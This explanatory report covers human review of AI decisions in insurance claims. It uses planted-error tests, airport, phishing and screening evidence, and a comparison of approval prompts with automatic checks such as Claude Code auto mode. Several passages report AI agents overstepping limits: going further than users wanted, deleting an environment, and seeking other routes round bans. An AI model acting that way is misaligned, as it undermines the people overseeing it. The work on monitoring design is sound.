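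If handlers catch 60% of 200 planted errors before a training course and 70% of another 200 afterwards, the improvement is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. Results for individuals are much less certain. With five handlers and 20 planted errors a week, each handler gets four, and one who catches two of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 15% to 85%. These small samples are another reason, besides the humane one, to follow Coney and report results for the team.

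The insurer must also decide what to tell its handlers about the tests. It can keep the whole programme secret, but probably only until the first debriefing. If it announces the time of each test, it measures what handlers can do when they try. The usual compromise is to tell them that tests happen but not when, as Hunter and colleagues recommend for live drills. Handlers who expect tests may check more carefully, which is welcome while the tests continue, but the results may overstate the catch rate if the insurer stops testing.

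### Withdrawing a planted error

A planted error must not reach a customer if a handler accepts it. The simplest protection is to plant the error in an old, closed claim with the names and dates changed. No customer is waiting for a decision on that claim, so approving it affects no one, provided the software has no live bank account to pay.

If the tester alters the recommendation on a live claim, the insurer needs several safeguards:

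- The software stores the original recommendation and marks the claim as a test in a field that handlers can't see.
- The payment and letter systems refuse to act on any claim with that mark.
- Once the handler has decided, the software tells her about the test, restores the original recommendation and returns the claim for a normal review, because nobody has yet reviewed the real output.
- At the end of the day, a person confirms that the number of errors withdrawn equals the number planted.

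The insurer should tell the handler that the claim was a test even when she catches the error, or she might call the customer about a problem that doesn't exist. It should also leave test claims out of its denial charts and any data it uses to train the system. Otherwise, the tests could set off a false alarm or teach the model the tester's invented mistakes.

An urgent claim may not leave time for a second review. For such claims, the insurer should test with closed cases only, or let handlers suspend testing, as Hunter and colleagues propose for doctors.

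### From the catch rate to the number of missed errors

Suppose the insurer plants 20 errors in a week and its handlers catch 12. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few tests the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 120 of 200, the estimate is still 60% and the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. Both are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples better than the usual textbook formula.

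The insurer can use this rate to estimate how many real errors got through:

real errors in all ≈ real errors caught ÷ catch rate on planted errors.

If the handlers caught 30 real errors in the same week, there were probably about 30 ÷ 0.60 = 50 in all, and they missed about 20. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by releasing marked fish and seeing what share they catch again.

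| Planted errors caught | Catch rate (95% interval) | Real errors in all | Real errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% (39% to 78%) | 50 (38 to 78) | 20 (8 to 48) |
| 120 of 200 | 60% (53% to 67%) | 50 (45 to 57) | 20 (15 to 27) |

These ranges allow only for uncertainty about the catch rate, but the number of real errors caught, 30 in this case, also depends partly on luck. Even if the insurer knew that its handlers catch exactly 60%, they would catch about 23 to 37 of 50 real errors in most weeks, and the estimate of the total would vary from 38 to 62. Combining the results of several weeks reduces this problem, but planting more errors in one week doesn't.

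The 30 must also be genuine errors. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the handlers also overturn about 25 correct decisions a week, so the log contains about 55 overrides. An insurer that counted them all as caught errors would estimate 92 errors instead of 50. Somebody therefore has to check whether each override was correct. These checks also give the insurer the false alarm rate, which it needs because a handler can pass every drill by rejecting everything.

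The formula's most important assumption is that handlers notice planted and real errors equally often. Suppose they catch 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones. The 30 real errors they caught were then out of 100, so they missed 70 rather than the 20 the formula gives. Planting more errors of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

Even if each planted error is realistic, the estimate of real errors can still be wrong if the planted errors come in a different mix from the real ones. Suppose handlers catch 90% of wrong amounts and 30% of misread exclusions. If the tester plants equal numbers of each, the overall catch rate is 60%. If the week's 50 real errors are 10 wrong amounts and 40 misread exclusions, handlers will catch 9 and 12 of them, or 21 in total. Dividing 21 by 60% gives an estimate of only 35 errors. Dividing each kind by its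 own catch rate gives the correct 10 and 40, but the insurer then needs to plant enough errors of each kind to measure both rates reliably.

The random sample of 50 claims a day can test the assumption. In four weeks it covers 1,000 claims, in which the assessor should find about 20 wrong system decisions if the true total is 50 a week, or about 40 if it is 100. The insurer can also measure the catch rate on real errors by looking up how many of these the handlers caught. But finding 20 real errors can take 1,000 assessments, while the insurer can plant 20 errors in a week. It therefore makes sense to plant errors for frequent results and use the sample every few months to check that those results are still believable.

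Neither the formula nor the interval accounts for errors that handlers cannot see. The mistyped threshold caused wrongful refusals that looked like any other refusal, so handlers could miss nearly all of them while still catching 60% of the planted errors.

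## What tests with planted errors have shown, and what they cost

Planted errors can be used to measure how many errors reviewers catch. They might also make reviewers catch more, because reviewers expect a test or learn from what they miss. The evidence that planted errors measure detection is much better than the evidence that they improve it.

Little of this evidence comes from AI review. Biro's experiment with faulty draft messages measured doctors' attention in a simulation, and Hunter and colleagues proposed reliance drills but did not report a trial of them. Airports and corporate IT departments have planted errors for much longer. Cervical screening shows what can go wrong when a laboratory checks its staff without planted errors.

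### Fictional weapons in airport baggage

Airport security screeners search X-ray images for bombs and guns that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a pre-recorded image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software added the item. If it did, the screener examines the X-ray again without it. If not, staff inspect the bag further. The software records every hit and miss.

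In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of these records from a European airport, where 728 screeners saw almost 1.2 million planted images. They first asked how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. To find out, they measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but experts recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining.

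| Reliability | Images needed per screener, first half-year | Images needed per screener, last half-year | Screeners who saw too few in the last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 100% |

These figures come from the Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted the airport's data well. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

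kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises its reliability to 1.4/1.7, or 0.82.

Screeners needed about twice as many images by the end because their scores had bunched together. As the average reached 90%, the real differences between people shrank and luck accounted for more of the remaining differences in scores. The screeners may have become better at finding weapons or more familiar with the images, and the study couldn't separate the two explanations. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of them a year, so screeners could see the same knife repeatedly. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

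If the insurer planted four errors a week for each handler, the test results would take 40 weeks to reach a reliability of 0.8 based on the airport's first set of figures, or 81 weeks based on its last. After a month, the reliability would be below 0.3, so any ranking of the handlers then would mostly reflect luck. Handlers may differ from each other more than screeners do, which would shorten the wait.

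Buser and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict detection of real weapons. The airport regularly recruits people to carry prohibited items through security, and the researchers compared the results of 1,184 of these covert tests with the same screeners' scores on planted images. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests on average. Their odds of passing rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their planted-image score, so a screener one standard deviation above average would pass roughly 85% of the tests, and one standard deviation below average, roughly 72%.

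The planted images therefore do measure screeners' ability to detect threats, but they overstate it, because screeners did better on them than in the covert tests. Even a modest gap matters, because if the insurer's handlers caught 90% of planted errors but only 79% of real ones, they would miss more than twice as many errors as the insurer estimated.

These results come from only one airport, and the covert tests are not a perfect standard, since the airport's quality team decided what to hide and where. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a moderate correlation between the two kinds of test in one set of data and none in another. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* had already warned that scores for individuals need a lot of data and a large library of representative items. It also recommends allowing for the difficulty of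 each item and the clutter in the bag.

The insurer could copy the covert tests by submitting a staged claim through its website. That would test the photo upload, the language model, the score and the handler together, whereas a planted error tests only the handler.

Planted images can also show when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which planted images showed that detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The initial drop was only 2%, but the decline accelerated as the shift went on. This gave managers a reason to rotate staff sooner, though the images did not prevent the decline themselves. The insurer could look for the same pattern by comparing catch rates at different times of day.

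### Whether planted targets help people find rare ones

Planted images might improve detection directly by making targets less rare. In an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, people searched simulated baggage for targets. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed quadrupled (summarised in Chen and Howe, 2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*).

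Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several obvious remedies that have failed, including making people wait before they answer, showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at, and presenting the image in two halves. Adding a second searcher has had mixed results, and Wolfe's team found that when one person misses a target, the other tends to miss it too.

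Wolfe's team had more success with bursts of frequent targets. They gave people 1,000 bags, of which 2% contained a target, and inserted ten blocks of 40 bags in which half contained one. After each bag in these blocks, people learned whether they had been right. People then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones. But they had mainly become more willing to report a target, so they also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell bags with targets from bags without them stayed about the same.

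Two later studies were more encouraging, finding that bursts raised the sensitivity of newly trained airport screeners and of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of disease. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners' improvement carried over when targets became rare again. This gain may not last, because other experiments found that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen cases, which a claims handler gets through in under an hour.

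The wider evidence suggests that the usual result is a greater willingness to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity did not change consistently. Professionals and novices did not differ detectably. The average shift may be exaggerated because the smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished.

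If rarity mainly makes people reluctant to report a target, planted targets should mainly make them more willing to report one. This could leave the insurer worse off, because the quick-to-overturn reviewer in the earlier comparison left 22 wrong decisions a day, against ten with no review.

Chen and Howe saw this happen in an experiment modelled on breast screening in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. They tested whether one reader who also received planted tumours would do better than two readers without them, for the same amount of work. The planted images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The participants, mostly students, knew that images had been planted and why.

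The first version, in which people looked for a letter T, gave weak evidence of better sensitivity. In the second, the targets were fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours. Participants found more of them, but the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but concluded that they couldn't recommend one.

The experiment had only 14 first readers in each version. The two versions also differed in how a suspected tumour was confirmed. With planted images, two reviewers in turn could accept it, which by itself would produce more hits and more false alarms. The result supports caution about planting errors in difficult judgments, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the planted errors.

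Becker and colleagues got a better result with an easier task. Students looked for a T among Ls in a series of images, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 images that each contained a T and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more of the other Ts, and false alarms stayed very rare. This is promising, but the task gave students little opportunity to raise false alarms because people seldom mistake an L for a T.

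Later experiments used two targets, a T and an O. When all the planted images contained one of them, students got no better at finding the other. When 80% of the planted images contained one target and 20% the other, detection of the common one rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at letters resembling the frequently planted target and didn't examine more letters overall, which may explain these results.

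An insurer that plants only wrong amounts should therefore expect its handlers to get better at noticing wrong amounts but not misread exclusions. Becker and colleagues think planting a range of weapons might still make people alert to weapons in general, but they did not test this.

The number of planted errors matters too. In Becker's first experiment, planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. To raise the share of wrong decisions in its queue from 2% to 25%, the insurer would have to plant about 153 errors a day. Reviewing them at 58 seconds each would take two and a half hours. The four a day that are enough to measure the handlers' attention would raise the share by less than one percentage point. Caruso and colleagues found that people's willingness to report a target shifts more when the share of targets differs by more percentage points, so planting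 four errors a day may do little to improve attention.

Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every case whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Becker gave some students feedback only on planted images, all of which contained a target, and they did better overall than students who didn't get this feedback. The insurer should probably tell handlers about each planted error but not confirm every correct approval.

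Airports offer evidence on whether these tests work outside a laboratory. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with those that hadn't, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. The airports that adopted it may also have made other changes that improved detection, though, and US performance data are secret.

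### Rescreening cervical smears

Cytologists who examine cervical smears are also more likely to miss abnormal samples when these are rare. In a Boston experiment, they missed 17% of abnormal samples when half the samples were abnormal, and 30% when only a few per cent were.

Most American laboratories estimate how many abnormal smears they miss by having a second person recheck slides that the first person called normal. Most estimate that they catch well over 95%, but large blinded studies have put the true figure at around 80%.

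The method fails because the second person misses abnormal slides too, and the more they miss, the more accurate the first person appears. Studies have found that rescreening catches only about 30% of the missed abnormalities when borderline ones count, and none when only more serious ones do. Suppose 1,000 slides are abnormal and the first cytologist catches 800. If a second cytologist finds 30% of the other 200, or 60, the laboratory concludes that the first caught 800 out of 860, or 93%. If the second finds none, the first appears to have caught everything.

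The laboratory could solve this problem by including slides it already knows to be abnormal, because it would then know how many there were to find. The insurer's daily sample of 50 claims has the same weakness, since it relies on an experienced assessor to recognise errors. Planting a few errors in that sample would show how far to trust the assessor's checks. The assessor, who has more time per claim than a handler, doesn't see the system's answer, so the planted errors would have to be in the evidence, such as an altered date on a repair estimate.

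### Fake phishing emails at a hospital

Many employers send their staff fake scam emails, known as phishing tests, and show a training page to anyone who clicks on the link. Hunter and colleagues suggest that the firms selling these tests could be a model for selling reliance drills. The tests have certainly succeeded as a business, but the evidence on whether they change behaviour is much less favourable.

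Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The hospital randomly divided staff into five groups and, over eight months in 2023, sent out ten different fake phishing emails, about one a month to each person. Employees in the control group who clicked on a link saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups learned that the email was a test and got either general advice or advice about that email, on a static page or in an interactive exercise.

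Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The choice of email made far more difference: 1% or 2% of staff fell for the least convincing ones, and over 30% fell for the most convincing. An employer without a control group could send a convincing email in January and a less convincing one in June, then credit its training with the improvement. The insurer could make the same mistake if its planted errors became easier to spot.

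One reason for the tiny effect is that few people received the training. In a typical test about 10% of staff clicked, so the other 90% saw no advice. Yet passing one test did not reliably predict passing the next, and more than half of all staff clicked at least once during the study. Over half the visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of the people who reached it formally completed the training. These figures imply that about one employee in 40 finished any training after a typical test.

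People who completed the interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later link. The exercise may have helped, or conscientious people may be more likely to finish it. People who completed more of the static pages were more likely to fail later. Annual security courses seemed to have no effect, since staff who had taken one recently clicked about as often as those who hadn't.

Earlier results are mixed. Several studies reported improvement over time, but some had no untrained group for comparison. Lain and colleagues, who had one, followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that people who received training failed more often. In a smaller later study they found a slight benefit from training, but an email warning of consequences for future failures worked just as well, so the benefit may come from the reminder.

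Everyone in the hospital study received the fake emails, including the control group, so the study can't show whether sending them makes staff more careful in general. It does show that staff change little after failing a test. Members of the control group never learned that they had failed, so the 2% includes any benefit from finding out.

The insurer has some advantages over the hospital. Looking for errors is part of a handler's job, whereas a nurse opens emails to get on with something else. Handlers would also encounter a planted error most days instead of once a month, and a manager can give them time to review the errors they missed. These advantages make feedback worth trying but don't show that it will work, so the insurer could test it by randomly leaving out some handlers at first.

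### Reminders to drivers

Partly automated cars monitor the driver's attention without planting errors. Sensors check whether the driver is holding the wheel or looking at the road, and the car sounds a warning if not. Hunter and colleagues recall that a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that police considered the crash entirely avoidable had the driver paid more attention to the road.

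However, a hand on the wheel is only an indirect sign of attention, like the time a handler spends on a claim. A driver who knows how long the car waits before sounding a warning can touch the wheel just in time and go back to a phone. A drop in warnings therefore doesn't prove that drivers are paying more attention. A test with planted errors is harder to pass without paying attention because the handler has to find the mistake.

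### Objections to planted errors

The most serious worry is that a planted error will reach a customer. This is easier to prevent at airports, because the fictional gun exists only on the screen and disappears when the screener responds. The insurer can block payments and letters on test claims. Buser and colleagues also warn that airport screeners who only ever see planted weapons may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted image. Frequent covert tests help, because they make screeners expect real weapons too. The insurer's handlers are less likely to make this mistake, since their queue contains about ten real errors a day.

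Others object that planted errors deceive staff. Telling staff about the tests removes much of the deception, and the benefit doesn't seem to depend on secrecy, since Chen and Howe's participants knew all about the planted images and still found more targets. Some methods do require lying. In *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012), researchers made people believe they had missed more targets than they had, and detection improved. An employer that misled its staff in this way would have trouble getting them to believe its true feedback afterwards.

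Even honest tests can damage trust. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which phishing tests caused stress, weariness with constant warnings and a loss of confidence. Employees in other studies said they liked the chance to practise, but they had volunteered for interviews, and staff who resent the tests are probably less likely to volunteer. Anonymous surveys before and after the programme starts would give the insurer a fairer picture.

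Tests can also turn into surveillance. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. The usual defence is that an employer may reasonably check whether people whose work protects others are doing it properly. This doesn't justify acting on unreliable scores, and by the last half-year at Buser's airport, 82% of screeners had seen too few images for a score reliable enough to justify consequences for an individual. The insurer would have even fewer results, so it should report scores for the whole team unless it is willing to wait a year or more for reliable individual scores.

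Reviewers may also learn to recognise signs of a test instead of the error itself. Screeners at one airport thought that about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that such images could undermine the whole method. In claims, an old photograph or a customer's name that the tester always uses might give the test away. Before relying on the scores, the insurer could mix planted errors with real ones and ask a few handlers to guess which are which. If they do much better than chance, the planted errors are too easy to recognise and need revising.

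Finally, people who expect tricks may reject too many good outputs. Threat image projection cannot easily detect this, because it counts only hits and misses on planted weapons, and screeners reject many ordinary bags for legitimate reasons, such as an oversized bottle of shampoo. The insurer can detect it by checking whether each override was correct, and it needs to, because a small rise in false alarms can cancel the benefit to customers. If the tests raise the catch rate from 60% to 70%, handlers will correct one more error a day, but if they also raise the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.2%, handlers will overturn one more correct decision a day.

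## When approval can be replaced and when it has to stay

An insurer that knows its handlers' catch rate and false alarm rate still has to choose among three options, each with serious defenders. It can try to improve the approvals, hand most of them to software, or keep them only for actions that could do serious or permanent harm.

### Keeping approval and supporting the reviewer

The best argument for keeping approval is that it can catch a mistake before the decision takes effect, while a sample or a control chart finds an ordinary mistake only afterwards. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that people outside the sample may never get their decision corrected. If a control chart leads the insurer to improve its system in April, that does not help a customer it wrongly refused in March.

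Defenders of approval can also say that many organisations never gave it a fair chance. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment service used from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much support jobseekers received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the staff who were supposed to check automated debt notices had targets that rewarded volume. Neither case shows how well people review decisions when their employer wants them to review well.

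The EDPS uses four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The reviewer needs a way to override the system, the information to judge its output, the freedom to disagree, and intentions that fit the role. The insurer could make much progress on the first three by changing its software, caseloads and targets, but the fourth is harder to meet. The EDPS cites a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones and often put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A handler who thinks the company prefers refusals may not see a wrongful refusal as a mistake.

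Good review also takes time. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that full review cancels the time that general-purpose AI saves. With a narrow tool, such as one that scores how well two faces match, an officer adds context that the tool lacks rather than checking its workings. But a language model that summarises a case file is doing the officer's own analysis, and the officer has to read the file to notice that the summary omits something important.

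If the insurer's handlers need ten minutes to assess a claim from scratch and full review takes as long, reviewing 500 claims a day takes 83 hours, and the AI saves no time. But checking is sometimes much quicker than doing the work, as the maze experiments showed. At three minutes a claim, the same reviews would take 25 hours. Relins and Birks's argument is therefore strongest for summaries and assessments, where the worst mistake may be an omission, and weaker where the output points to evidence that a reviewer can check quickly.

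### Replacing most approvals with automatic checks

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He blames the "normalisation of deviance", in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice. A nurse responds to every alarm on her first day, but after weeks of false alarms she may miss a real emergency.

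Others object to the delay. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports that, at a security conference in March, Francis deSouza of Google Cloud said many defence processes are too slow with a person in them when AI agents are attacking. Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of information security, said at the same conference that human approval was not a long-term solution for large operations.

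The usual alternative leaves people in charge of the rules. Emre Kazim, in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), proposes that one AI system monitor another while people set the thresholds and can inspect and reverse what happens. Amazon combines fixed bans on destructive actions with a maximum set of permissions for each agent and narrower permissions for each task. Brandwine adds that an agent that learns only that it may not delete a database tends to look for another way to reach the same goal, and that explaining the reason for the ban works much better. He gives no figures for this.

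These advocates have a commercial interest. Kazim runs a company that sells AI governance software, and Amazon benefits if its customers can run thousands of agents without paying people to approve each step, as Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*.

After a series of outages, Amazon also added a requirement that a senior engineer sign off on AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice which an AI agent drew from an outdated internal wiki (Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*). According to Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, Brandwine objects to high-speed approval,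 not to all human supervision. If so, the two policies are compatible, because a senior engineer who studies a code change has a very different job from someone who approves several actions a minute.

A bigger problem for this position is that an automatic check needs a definition of an error. Relins and Birks argue that open-ended text has no settled standard of correctness, since a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. If they are right, software will struggle to judge such text for the same reason that people do. They want police forces to prefer narrow tools where possible and to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can show how it behaves in police work. They don't recommend automating the review.

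### Keeping approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions

The third position is that attention is scarce. One reviewer with 500 claims has 58 seconds for each, but could spend 24 minutes on each of the 20 most important. Arthurs proposes in Insurance Thought Leadership that insurers sort their decisions into three groups before they choose how many to review. In the first group, the machine decides because the pattern is stable and the cost of an error is under control. In the second, the machine advises and a named person decides. The third group stays with people because the decisions involve values, precedent or serious consequences. He would also increase scrutiny automatically after events such as a model change, a burst of complaints or a jump in overrides.

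It is hard to know in advance which decisions are high-stakes. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether somebody vulnerable needs protection. They also warn that many minor uses can together affect an organisation more than one major use. The insurer's mistyped threshold caused three wrongful refusals a day, and a rule that required approval only for large claims would have stopped none of them.

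It is usually easier to tell whether an action is reversible. Deleting the only copy of a file is irreversible, and so is sending customers' medical records to the wrong company. Some cases are borderline. For example, the insurer can reverse a refusal only if it learns of the mistake and the customer still wants the money. But the insurer can often make an action reversible, such as by archiving files before an agent deletes them or holding unusual payments for a day. Fewer actions then need approval, and nobody has to predict which ones will go wrong.

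### How Claude Code replaced its approval prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. In this mode, a separate AI check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness because most commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they objected when the question seemed worth their time. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, so many users went from no checking to automatic checking.

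Anthropic also measured the catch rate directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance didn't depend on session length.

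This is some of the strongest evidence for replacing approvals, but Anthropic ran the study on its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. The published comparison also gives no false alarm rates, so nobody can work out the net benefit from it.

Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a false alarm rate for the version it describes, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. That version also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

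Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may reflect the work they were doing.

Auto mode doesn't remove people entirely. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended running auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can do less damage. In practice, this is close to the third position.

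The insurer shouldn't expect similar results on its claims. A clearly dangerous command is often recognisable from its text and the user's request, but a refusal letter looks much the same whether or not the rust predates the policy.

### Five failures and what catches them

Which controls the insurer needs depends on how its system is likely to fail. The table applies each control to five kinds of failure.

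| Failure | Approval | Documented decision logic | Output checks | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system misreads one ordinary claim | Before it takes effect, if the handler notices | After an appeal, if somebody examines the record | Before it takes effect if it breaks a hard limit; otherwise a one-in-ten chance of entering the day's sample | Don't catch it, but show how often handlers would |
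| The error rate rises slowly | Corrects some cases, but the handler may not see the trend | Only if somebody analyses the override log | Within days or months, depending on the size of the rise and how soon correct answers arrive | Don't catch it |
| Somebody enters the wrong threshold | Almost never | On the first day, if software compares live and approved settings | Often after weeks | Don't catch it |
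| An agent is about to delete a live database | Before the deletion, if the reviewer sees and understands the exact command | Only helps to reconstruct events afterwards | Before the deletion, if the agent lacks permission; charts are too late | Show beforehand whether reviewers stop such commands |
| The reviewer is too tired to read | This is the control that has failed | Review times may give a hint | Slowly, and only if the insurer checks which errors the handler corrected | Within days for blatant errors, weeks for realistic ones |

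A tired reviewer is hard to detect from the final decisions. If a handler stops reading and approves everything, the share of wrong decisions rises only from about 1.8% to 2.0%. Four weeks of samples would then contain about 20 wrong decisions instead of 18, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The insurer would learn much more by checking what the handler did with the system's 20 mistakes in those samples. An attentive handler would have corrected about 12 of them, while one who approved everything would have corrected none.

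A rise in the system's errors and a fall in the handler's catch rate can also cancel out in the override log. Suppose errors rise from 10 a day to 25 while the catch rate falls from 60% to 24%. The handler still corrects six errors a day, so the log looks normal, but missed errors have risen from four a day to 19. Planted errors would reveal the lower catch rate, and the random sample would reveal the higher error rate.

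A wrong rule is hardest to find when the insurer approved it, because the system's settings will match the approved ones. Checking a random sample of claims will expose the mistake only if the assessor decides each claim on the evidence, since an assessor who applies the same rule will always agree with the system.

For irreversible actions, limiting what the agent can do is usually a better first defence than requiring approval. Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business* describes two outages at Amazon's cloud division after engineers let an in-house AI coding tool make changes. In one, the tool deleted and recreated an entire coding environment. Amazon attributed the incidents to "user access control", not to the AI's autonomy. If that is right, tighter permissions could have prevented the deletion no matter how carefully anyone was watching. But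 some agents need destructive permissions to do their job, and a person should approve each destructive action those agents take.

### Why two layers do not simply multiply

Since every control misses something, organisations often combine them. Suppose an automatic check misses 50% of errors and a reviewer misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of errors get past both. But if every error that the reviewer misses is also one that the check misses, 40% get past both. Out of 100 errors, the results would be:

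| | Both catch it | Only the check catches it | Only the reviewer catches it | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The check and the reviewer have the same individual miss rates in both rows. In the second, however, the check adds nothing, because the reviewer alone would also have missed 40. The share of errors that gets through is always

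check's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate on the errors the check missed.

The second factor is 40% if the misses are independent and 80% if they overlap as much as possible. The insurer can estimate it by planting only errors that its automatic check missed.

The check and the reviewer will probably miss some of the same errors, because a claim that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Both may also rely on the same incomplete evidence, for example if the customer's best photograph never reached the insurer. The reviewer may also miss more than the 40% of errors that the insurer measured before it installed the check. A check that removes half the errors cuts the error rate in the reviewer's queue from 2% to about 1%, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. A reviewer who knows about the check may also rely on it to catch errors.

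Having two people review a decision raises the same problem. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person sees the first one's decision, from parallel review, in which they decide separately. Parallel review stops either reviewer from influencing the other, but two handlers with the same training can still misunderstand the same exclusion.

Anthropic's experiment shows that a second layer can add little. The automatic check blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only six that the check allowed. These figures imply that both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, compared with about 100 if their misses had been independent. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Adding their rejections to the check's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

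False alarms make the result worse because those from the check and the reviewer nearly add up. If each rejects 1% of correct decisions, and either can overturn a decision, together they will overturn about ten of the insurer's 490 correct decisions each day. Even if the two miss errors independently, the insurer would end up with two missed errors and about ten new ones, for a total of about 12 wrong decisions, compared with ten if it had no review. It would do better to let the check send suspicious claims for a careful second look than to let it overturn decisions by itself.

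### Who answers for the decision

Some people think accountability requires a named person, whatever the catch rate. A customer who loses money because of a wrong decision can't question software or demand an apology from it. On this view, the insurer should keep a handler's name on every refusal, even if the handler rarely changes the result.

Madeleine Elish, whom the EDPS quotes, argues that the named person may only absorb the blame. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human operator protects the technology by taking the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash. The EDPS compares this with aviation, where the label "pilot error" can hide poor training, confusing instruments or pressure from the airline. When somebody misses an alert, the EDPS would ask why the system produced more alerts than a person could manage.

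The refused claim for the dented door shows how this could happen. The decision record shows that a handler accepted the refusal after 41 seconds. It contains no information about the person who typed 70 instead of 80 or the manager who gave the handler 500 claims to review that day, so anyone looking for someone to blame would find the handler first.

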